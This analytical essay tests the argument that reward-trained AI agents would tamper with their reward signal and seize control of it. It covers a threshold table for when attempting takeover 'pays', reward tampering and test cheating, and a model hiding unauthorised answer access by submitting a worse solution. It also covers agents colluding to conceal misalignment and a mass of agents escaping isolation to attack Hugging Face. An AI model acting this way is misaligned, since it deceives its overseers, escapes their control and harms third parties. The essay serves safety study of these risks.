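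Inexact updating mostly causes delay. Suppose a learner shifts its log-odds only half as far as Bayes' rule requires. The paper test, with its one in a thousand chance of a glitch, should multiply the odds on the proximal hypothesis by 1,000, but this learner multiplies them by about 32. Starting from a probability of 0.01, it reaches 0.24 after one test and 0.91 after two, while an exact Bayesian reaches 0.91 after one.

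An agent fails more seriously when it doesn't work out what a hypothesis implies. Bayesian theory assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. An agent might know how its camera works without realising that a printed card would raise its reward. It would then have no experiment to consider, however well it understood the value of information in general. More computing time makes this failure less likely, so it only delays an agent that keeps thinking, but it is an obstacle for one with a small, fixed amount of computation per decision.

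### Shallow search

A planner with ten options at each step of a twenty-step task has 10²⁰ possible plans to examine. If it divides the task into four equal stages, and chooses the right stages, it has only 400,000 to examine. People also plan in stages. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city but not each footstep.

An agent with a shallow search can still have a long horizon if it has a good estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that plans only one step ahead and relies on such an estimate for everything after that.

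The paper test takes only a few steps, so shallow search barely weakens premise 4, that the agent loses little by testing. Taking lasting control of the camera is much harder to plan, because nobody has done it before and the agent has to guess which stages are useful. Premise 5 is only that such a plan exists. A limited planner may fail to find it, or find a poor one and lose to people who are worse at planning but control the power supply. It could therefore know that its reward is only a signal long before it could secure that signal.

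### The boundary between the agent and its world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change the player. Nothing in AIXI's world can rewrite its program. AIXI can learn that reward depends on the camera, but it has no hypothesis in which its own reasoning takes place in the computer beside the camera.

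An ideal agent of this kind might guard the camera but neglect the computer it runs on. A real learner that has read about computers could identify that machine and protect both. In this respect a limited agent could be better than the ideal one at gaining lasting control, so removing the idealisation strengthens the argument.

It also removes much of the theory. *Embedded Agency* argues that an agent inside its world faces problems that are "different in kind" from the one AIXI solves, so one can't treat such an agent as AIXI with small errors. Wyeth and Hutter examine a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions and its observations by the same rules. They test it in a very simple environment where the agent directly controls its reward, which equals its last action, either 0 or 1.

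They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The result is limited, because no computer program could generate such a sequence and the agent's own choices might never produce one. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 also fixes the problem in every environment without randomness. Still, even an agent with unlimited computing power needed a technical repair to guarantee that it would learn the simplest possible fact about where its reward comes from. Premise 1 is plausible for real learners because of what they can evidently learn about machines, and this branch of theory adds little support.

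### Plans that are only nearly the best

An agent with any of these limits will often choose a plan that falls somewhat short of the best. How much this matters depends on how much better tampering is than the alternative. Let $V_T$ be the expected reward of the best plan that interferes with the reward channel and $V_H$ that of the best plan that doesn't. If

$$
V_T - V_H > \varepsilon,
$$

then every honest plan is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best, and an agent that always stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best has to interfere. If the difference is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the agent may do either.

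The same comparison works for the other decisions in the argument. The table shows it for the earlier examples, where honest work earns 0.7 per step, control earns 1 per step, and the proximal hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.01.

| Decision | Advantage of the plan the argument predicts | As a share of the total reward at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Run the paper test, with 10,000 steps left | 25 | 0.36% |
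| Take control once the test has succeeded, if control is certain to work | 3,000 | 30% |
| Improve a one-in-a-million defence tenfold | 0.9 years in a million | 0.00009% |
| Take the last 1% of energy from people | 9 hours in a million years | 0.0000001% |

An agent that stays within 1 per cent of the best plan would have to take control of its reward once it knew that control would work. It might never run the test, but it could learn the same thing from a fault or a manual. Its pursuit of reward would leave its treatment of people almost completely undetermined, since sparing them and starving them are both well within 1 per cent of the best. The weaker conclusion, that the agent interferes with its reward, therefore holds for approximate planners much better than the conclusion that people die, but this gives little assurance that people would be safe.

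Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove a result on a neighbouring question. Everitt and others had shown in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite its own program. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose plan, judged at the start, may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and a maximum reward of 1 a step, the agent's expected loss by step $t$ can be as large as about

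$$
\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).
$$

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future when deciding how to rewrite itself, so a large loss far ahead counts for little now. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the bound reaches the maximum possible loss after about 66 steps. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, it takes about 11,500 steps, so far-sighted agents are safer from this kind of decay. Agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount factors don't get steadily worse in this way.

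The theorem concerns worst cases of self-modification, so it doesn't establish whether a nearly optimal agent keeps its incentive to tamper with its reward. It does cast doubt on the idea that an imperfect agent would guard a camera for a million years, since such an agent might rewrite itself into one that neglects the camera. By the same reasoning, an agent that began by serving the box might stop doing so.

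### Planning inside a trained network

The agent discussed so far is a program that scores plans with an explicit world-model. Its developers can identify the part that predicts reward and the part that picks the highest prediction, and the limits above apply to those parts. In a network trained by reward, any planning happens somewhere in the network's internal calculations, and only because training favoured it.

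Such a network may finish training with no tendency to tamper. Suppose it has a one in a million chance of covering the camera in each training episode. Over 10,000 episodes, it has a 99 per cent chance of never doing so, in which case training never rewards it for covering the camera. An interviewer for Hear This Idea compared this to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps the dog in each litter that does a trick best, later dogs do the trick well, but none of them learns that somebody was selecting them.

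Cohen extends his argument about agents that play many new video games to cover a network that plays Mario and has learned to attend to the score at the bottom of the screen. He expects the network to try to interfere with its view of the score, even if it never did so in training. It would be applying to something new its general habit of finding out what changes the score and then doing that.

Whether the habit extends that far depends on what the network knows and how training shaped it. A network that knows screens and cameras can be covered knows enough to tamper, but it may have no reason to do so if training taught it only to play well. The argument is weaker for a network that sees no score or other sign of success while working, because it has no such observation to interfere with.

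Simulated experience could supply the missing practice, but it would teach the network only what the world-model already predicts. If the proximal hypothesis has a probability of 0.01, covering the camera earns an average of 0.208 a step in simulation, against 0.7 for honest work, so simulated training would teach the network not to cover it. Above a probability of 0.625, simulated training would teach the network to cover the camera.

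A network with a memory could do slightly better in the first case. It could cover the camera briefly, see whether the reward rises, and go back to work if it doesn't. This earns about 0.703 a step, before subtracting the reward lost during the test. A network could learn to test its reward channel this way without having touched a real camera. But the difference is only 0.003, and random variation in training might easily hide it. Simulation makes tampering much more likely when the world-model already favours the proximal hypothesis.

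### The comparison with evolution

People are often cited as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, which is roughly a person's success in passing on genes through their own children and those of relatives. Yet hardly anybody sets out to maximize it, and many people have never heard of it. Training on reward might likewise produce agents that get a lot of reward without trying to.

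Cohen accepts the comparison but thinks evolution is a slow and crude optimizer. He expects people to move towards maximizing fitness explicitly over many more generations, unless something irreversible happens first. He argues that learning algorithms will discard less successful policies much faster than evolution does. They can also train on imagined situations, such as a world with sperm banks, before those situations occur.

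He is right about speed. A heritable trait that gives its bearers 1 per cent more surviving children would take about 700 generations, or some 17,000 years, to spread from one person in a thousand to half the population. A training run could make 700 updates in a tiny fraction of that time.

But a faster algorithm learns to intervene in its reward sooner only if the intervention occurs, in reality or in simulation, and earns reward. If the camera is never covered during training, a fast algorithm is no more likely than a slow one to favour covering it. Training also stops when developers fix a network's settings and put it to work. Cohen allows that an irreversible event might similarly leave people as evolution's unfinished product. Even if further selection would have produced a reward maximizer, that is little evidence about how a network behaves when it gets no further selection.

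Faster evolution also needn't produce people who think about fitness. It might produce people who badly want to donate to sperm banks, just as evolution produced people who like sugar. Cohen could answer that these people would behave the same way as people who want fitness. They would in familiar situations, but they might not in new ones.

The comparison between people and reinforcement learners is weakest on feedback, and this difference favours Cohen's argument. People get no running report of their inclusive fitness, but a reinforcement learner that keeps receiving reward while it works can form hypotheses about that reward and test them. People are therefore better evidence about networks that receive no reward after training than about agents that go on learning from it.

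### When weaker agents would hold back

Cohen expects agents that can't take over the world to avoid visible tampering, because people would shut them down. This assumes that a weaker agent can still plan quite well. Its planning has to take into account that people are watching, predict their response and give weight to the reward it would lose. Many limited learners will fall short of this. A simple program that stumbles on a false source of reward will exploit it in full view, since it has no model of its operators.

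Visible tampering might therefore become common as agents get better at finding ways to do it, then rare as they learn to foresee the consequences. Fewer incidents could mean that developers had solved the problem or that agents had begun to wait. *Embedded Agency* uses Nick Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the case where a system behaves as intended during training while planning to take control later. It also says that a measure can track its target well under weak optimization, then fail with little or no warning as optimization gets stronger.

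Some agents would attempt to intervene because they overestimated their chances, and their failures would provide some warning. Suppose that an attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 70 per cent chance of success, and that the real chance is 10 per cent. If one agent in fifty wrongly put its chance above 70 per cent, a thousand independently trained agents would make about twenty attempts, most of which would fail. Agents with better judgement would make this mistake less often, so these warnings would become rarer as agents approached the point where they could succeed.

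The level of ability at that point depends on the agent's horizon. In the earlier example, people replace the agent after ten years of honest work, which bring it a total reward of 7. If it has to decide at the start, it should try to take control if its chance of success is at least 7 divided by its horizon in years.

| Horizon | Lowest chance of success worth trying for |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% |
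| 20 years | 35% |
| 100 years | 7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.7% |

Two equally skilled agents could be on opposite sides of the threshold because one looks further ahead. Better security raises the threshold by lowering every agent's chance of success, and a stable, well-rewarded job raises it by giving the agent more to lose. To know how close an agent is to the threshold, developers would have to test what it can do and also estimate how far ahead it looks and how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

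An agent must also understand where its reward comes from before it can plan to intervene in how that reward is provided. If it gains this understanding well before it has the power to take control, there will be a period in which a capable planner behaves well because it expects an attempt to take control would fail. If it gains the power first, a single accidental discovery about the reward channel could change its behaviour at once, without such a period.

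## What experiments and incidents with trained systems show

A direct test of the 2022 argument would recreate the magic box and the sheet of paper. It would start with a learner whose reward signal has always matched the state of the world. The experimenters would then give the learner an easy way to make the two differ, and record whether it does so and what it does next. No published experiment appears to have all of these parts.

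To be informative, such a test would need a learner that keeps receiving reward and can change its behaviour in response, or it could learn nothing from covering the camera. The test would also need a comparison, such as a second camera that does not affect the reward. A learner that covered both cameras equally often might just be exploring. One that covered only the camera that determined its reward, and then kept the paper there, would be behaving as Cohen predicts.

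The existing evidence lacks at least one of these parts, and it mixes behaviours that have different implications for the argument. A system may investigate how it is scored, as we would expect from Premises 1 and 2. It may raise its score at the expense of the task, which is the modest conclusion. Or it may finish the task by a forbidden shortcut, which it could do without any view about scoring.

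### Learners that find tampering by trial and error

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) mentions a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. This looks very similar to the example of the sheet of paper. But a learner can stumble on such a trick without understanding it, as the Q-learning program did with its false tile.

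*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world for studying this kind of tampering. The world stores the reward as the distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or carry away. In most simulators, reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. The experimenters measure tampering as the difference between the number they wrote to the blocks and the number the agent reads.

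In one task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. An agent that learned by copying a demonstrator gathered apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent read advice from the blocks about how good each action was and took the action rated best at that moment. It gathered apples until it happened to come near a block, then picked the block up.

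The reinforcement learner was clearly pursuing a score. Its behavior supports the modest conclusion for a world in which the reward channel is an object the agent can reach, as Premise 5 requires. But moving the blocks earned far more reward than apples did during training, so the learner never had two explanations that both fitted all its past rewards. Kumar and colleagues report these results as qualitative observations, and they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the blocks in working order.

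Africa and Ting's experiment had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, a model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In a second, it graded itself the same way, but an outside measure of quality set the reward. A third used the outside measure without self-grading.

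When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward and Llama did not grade itself, both were about 0.20. The average grade for summaries exceeded their average quality by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it wasn't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do its task.

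This experiment again shows a model pursuing a score, and again leaves out the ambiguity. The reward equalled the grade from the first round, so Africa and Ting tested what a model does with a channel it controls, not whether it would discover one. They trained the model with REINFORCE, which can raise the grades without the model forming any hypothesis about them.

### Tampering that doesn't pay

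A planner tampers with its reward because it expects to receive more that way. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that some learners tampered even though they would have received more reward by doing their task.

The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, they had three simulated needs, which grew over time and which exploring, picking things up and opening doors relieved. The agents' "drive" $D$ was the sum of the squares of the needs, and each step paid them the amount by which $D$ fell. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, these payments add up to

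$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(D_t-D_{t+1}\big) \;=\; D_0-D_T \;\le\; D_0 \;=\; 3\times 0.5^2 \;=\; 0.75.
$$

Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gives a reward of 0.75, which is the most that pressing can give in total. Reaching the goal in 17 steps adds about 0.98 for the task alone. The best plan is therefore to press the button once or twice and also fetch the key.

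Metoyer's agents, trained with PPO, didn't find this plan. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it. The agents with the button ended up choosing their actions almost at random. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

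Metoyer calculated after the experiments that solving the task was the better plan, and checked this on 200 sampled layouts for each task. In every layout, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75. The agents had therefore failed to learn the better plan. An agent that satisfied Premise 2 would have used the button and still done its work, at least where the button's benefit is so limited. Weak learners don't necessarily tamper less than ideal planners, and they may tamper in ways that harm the task for no gain.

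### Gaming that spreads beyond its training

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), language models trained on easier tasks that they could game sometimes went on to alter their own reward. Metoyer describes this as generalisation to reward tampering. The result bears on Cohen's expectation that a network will interfere with its score in situations not encountered in training.

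That supports one step of Cohen's argument, since a habit of gaming tasks can extend to interfering with the reward itself. However, the models had already practised gaming, so the experiment doesn't test Cohen's larger claim about networks that have only learned to earn reward well. A model that alters its reward is pursuing a score, but it may not have investigated where the reward came from.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the effects of reward hacking in production training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite this work as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They suggest that the models come to treat the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, as a target separate from doing the task.

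Another explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating learns to misbehave in general, without any goal concerning the grader. This would still be a problem for developers, but it would not support the missing premise that trained networks plan with reward as their goal.

Ordinary training can also make gaming more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, most of which have answers a program can check. In seven of eight test environments, this training raised the average rate at which the models exploited flaws. After training, the models also talked more about considerations relevant to gaming, but they may have had similar considerations before and only learned to express them. These results mostly concern shortcuts, so they bear on Premise 1 only where a model's reasoning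 refers to the scoring.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, come closest to testing the two hypotheses about the box and the camera. In training, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as a model that does what the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers try to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about the grader.

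In one experiment, two copies of the same model were each trained on a large set of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then face a coding task in which they have to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by using it.

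The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

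The later version sided with the grader in both conditions, even when that meant disappointing the leadership by being honest. The gap between the conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. The large change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing didn't make the later version less honest, because it already broke its promise at about the same rate without them.

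A second set of tests used harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, o3's tendency to follow the grader rather than users, leadership or a fictional EU law generally grew during training. Its preferences among the other three changed much less. The researchers also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it that others had trained to hack its rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

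This is fairly direct evidence that reward training can produce a network whose choices depend on what it predicts will earn reward. It also bears on Premise 3, because these models evidently didn't have an overwhelming bias towards what the developers wanted. The results cover mainly coding tasks, and the method is imperfect. The researchers tested it on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

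The experiment lacks the step that distinguishes Cohen's argument. The model learns from the documents that the grader and the developers disagree, so it has nothing to find out by experiment. Writing what the grader likes also leaves the grader in charge. The measurement can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or, like the agent Quintin Pope described, to protect some other goal from further training.

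### Models that look into their scoring

Premise 1 has better support. Højmark and colleagues found that some of the o3 versions searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal such behaviour. Two versions reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts on those tests.

They also cite results from Anthropic that don't depend on what a model writes down. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it was using this representation to earn reward.

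So some trained networks do model the process that scores them, because doing so is useful. But they have usually identified only a grading program or what it scores highly, which falls short of working out whether reward depends on the program's result, the file that stores that result, or a cell in memory. Reading the grading program is also not necessarily an experiment, and resembles the case of the agent that learns about its reward from a manual.

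In another of Anthropic's cases, an instance of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then tried to hide this by submitting a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The instance took a shortcut, but it also planned for how people might respond, which simple learners like the one in REALab don't do.

### What counts as success for GPT-5.6 Sol

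When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
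|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimate varies by a factor of more than twenty depending on the scoring rule. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

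In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol took a shortcut by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. The second case comes closer to Premises 2 and 4, because the model gave up little to gain information that could improve its final score. But it could find out what the tests required without considering whether passing them was the real goal.

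METR cautions that the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts and the wording of the instructions. Some of these attempts may therefore reflect what the model thought the instructions allowed. The evaluation focused on ability, so it can't show whether the model made these attempts because it wanted a high score or because it was willing to finish the task by any means.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR that the model had tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Evaluators testing the finished model can't easily distinguish such concealment from real improvement.

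### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

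Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had already worked out what answer to submit, but a paper they had read about the benchmark led them to believe that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand the scorer, and less to steal solutions.

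The investigators classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of other attempts. The categories overlap because one agent could have several reasons. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent, although the investigators often found these two motives hard to separate.

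The incident matters for Premise 1 because the agents were wrong about how they were scored. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained the answer, so they could have passed by submitting it. Their hypothesis about where their score came from was detailed, and a person who had read the same paper might well have believed it. Evidently, a plausible but incorrect hypothesis about its scoring is enough to lead an agent to cause serious harm in pursuit of a pass.

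Submitting the answer would have been an obvious experiment, but Premise 4 failed for an agent acting alone because submitting ended its run. It would have risked its only attempt and never seen the result. The agents partly overcame this by working together. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts so that others would learn about the scorer. Several of them believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. Others gave up a real chance of passing, which a planner interested only in its own score wouldn't do.

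One agent's reasoning came close to a value-of-information calculation. It considered interfering with the scoring but decided against it, estimating that interference would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its attempt in more than 20 per cent.

The agents therefore investigated the scoring intensively, but as a means to a passing score. In this they resemble Cohen's agent, except that they would be shut down before any score reached them. A reward maximizer could pursue a score it would never observe if it tried to maximize reward it no longer received, but so could a system that had learned to complete its assigned task.

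The agents also didn't behave like planners waiting for the right moment. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Many knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Cohen expects the threat of a shutdown to restrain weaker agents, but it gave these agents little reason to hold back because they had only a few days to run anyway.

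Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents wanted permanent control of a score. Many stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The incident shows that agents can do a lot of damage even if they run only for a short time, but it offers little evidence on whether a plan for lasting control exists or whether people would lose a contest for that control.

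The findings on motive deserve some caution. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records and didn't have time to check its classifications in detail. About 5 per cent of the agents involved were instances of that same model. The 100 agents had also read one another's messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 100 independent cases would be. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, so it can't establish whether the agents had learned to value a score or to keep trying, by any available means, when a task turned out to be impossible.

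## Agents that learn the goal in another way

The magic-box agent covers its camera because it ranks plans by the number it expects to receive. Designers could instead build an agent that judges its plans by some other standard, gets feedback about actions it isn't taking, or infers its goal from what a person does.

### Drawing the magic box as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utilities, which are the quantities the agent tries to maximize. A solid arrow runs from a cause to whatever it can affect. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

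For the magic box, draw a square for the agent's action and a diamond for its reward. Between them, draw circles for the state of the world, the number on the box, the sheet of paper and the camera's picture. If the proximal hypothesis is true, solid arrows form two routes from the action to the reward:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{action} \to \text{world} \to \text{box} \to \text{picture} \to \text{reward}\\
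&\text{action} \to \text{paper} \to \text{picture} \to \text{reward}
\end{aligned}
$$

Dotted arrows run from the picture and the reward to the agent's next action, because the agent will know both by then.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use such diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to look for instrumental goals, which are things an agent has reason to bring about as a means to reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a utility. The sheet of paper lies on such a path. If the distal hypothesis were true, the arrow into the reward would come from the box instead of the picture, and the path through the sheet of paper would not reach the reward.

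A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. If a program gave a reward of 1 for every picture, the arrows would be the same, but the agent would have no reason to hold up the paper.

The arrows in a diagram also have to represent real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities but different conclusions about what the agent has reason to control. Under an earlier definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an agent has reason to control a variable if it would gain from being able to set it however it liked. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this includes events the agent can't bring about. For example, the magic-box agent would gain if its designers had given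 it a program that read every picture as a 1, but it can't change what they did before it began to act.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number. In the magic box, it is the character-recognition program. An agent tampers with the function if it alters the program, its output or the feedback that people use to train it. It tampers with the input if it feeds the unaltered program false information, as in the sheet of paper example. A self-driving car would also be tampering with an input if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

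Their remedy for tampering with the function is current-reward-function optimization, which they trace to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at that step. An ordinary agent at step $k$ ranks plans by the sum on the left, while the redesigned agent uses the sum on the right:

$$
\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)
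$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. The redesigned agent predicts the future a plan would produce, then scores that future with its current program.

Suppose honest work would bring the number on the box to 0.7, while rewriting the character reader so that it always outputs 1 would let the number fall to 0.2. An ordinary agent expects a reward of 1 from the rewrite. The redesigned agent applies today's program to a picture of the box showing 0.2, so it scores the rewrite at 0.2 and chooses honest work instead. It would benefit if today's program were different, but no action it takes now can change that.

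The designers may want to correct the program later, so it matters how the agent plans for a change in its own goal. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes a certain square, and the agent can change the reward settings itself by standing on other squares.

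| How the agent plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | Sets the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function and takes into account that a new one would change its later choices | Avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks |
| Uses the current function and plans as if it would always keep it | Lets the user correct the error, then collects diamonds |

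When planning, the agent in the last row ignores how a correction would affect its later choices, so it has no reason to resist one. But it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents.

This agent is guaranteed to have no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions, and the score for a step must depend on the state at that step, not on the program installed by then. The first assumption could fail if other people inspected the program to decide whether to cooperate, since the agent might then alter it to impress them. The agent in the middle row also needs the reward function to carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, that agent might change the program to learn something from the user's reaction.

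In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment in a similar grid world. A standard learner quickly found that it could get more reward by changing the reward function. The redesigned learner received less of this reward but was much better at collecting diamonds. It had learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds and used whichever one applied under the current reward function. It also needed "query access", meaning the designers told it how to read the function.

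An agent with this design doesn't aim its plans at the reward it will receive, which the argument assumes without listing as a premise. But the design doesn't stop the agent from changing what is in front of the camera. If the agent holds up a sheet with a 1 on it, the current character reader will read a 1, so the plan scores 1 under the current function too.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

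To account for the paper, the reward function needs more information than one picture. It could use the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which would include picking up the paper. Everitt and colleagues note that if some fixed plan reliably does the task, a history-based function that rewards only that plan solves the problem. But designers who knew the plan could simply program the agent to follow it.

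A more practical idea, from Bill Hibbard, is to apply the reward function to the agent's *belief* about the world. An agent that has just covered the camera knows that the picture comes from its own sheet. If it believes the box still reads 0.2, the function gives 0.2. Everitt and colleagues argue that such an agent has no instrumental goal to interfere with its beliefs if it also plans as if its way of forming them would never change.

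This works only if the function can find the right belief. In a neural network, the belief is a long list of numbers whose meaning nobody has written down. One network might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A function that suited one network would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other.

The designers could train the function to locate the agent's belief about the box. But if all their examples came from ordinary operation, the agent's belief about the picture would fit them equally well, so the training data would contain the same ambiguity. The designers would need examples in which the camera was covered, with an independent record of what the box displayed. The network would also need to have beliefs about the box, and if it only learns to predict its observations, nothing in its training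 would lead it to represent something that never affects them.

If a belief-based design succeeds, Premise 3 is false, because the designers, rather than the agent, decide that the goal is about the box. The guarantees for this design and for current-reward-function optimization apply to the objective that the designers write down. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that a trained model pursues an objective of its own.

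### Feedback about a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) leaves the reward channel open to tampering but changes which action the feedback affects. A supervisor gives approval, a rating of how good an action would be, including its later consequences. The agent therefore has to consider only the approval for its next action.

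Ordinary approval learning still strengthens an agent's tendency to cover the camera if doing so raises the feedback. Uesato and colleagues avoid this by drawing two actions independently from the agent's current policy at each step. The agent performs one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. It then uses the feedback to adjust only its tendency to choose $k$.

Suppose the supervisor's true approval is 0.7 for honest work and 0.2 for covering the camera. The agent covers the camera one step in ten, which adds 0.8 to the feedback it receives at that step.

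| Action whose probability changes | True approval | Average feedback, ordinary learning | Average feedback, decoupled learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Covering the camera | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

In decoupled learning, the corruption adds 0.08 on average to both rows, because the camera is as likely to be covered when the question is about honest work as when it is about covering the camera. So honest work keeps its advantage of 0.5.

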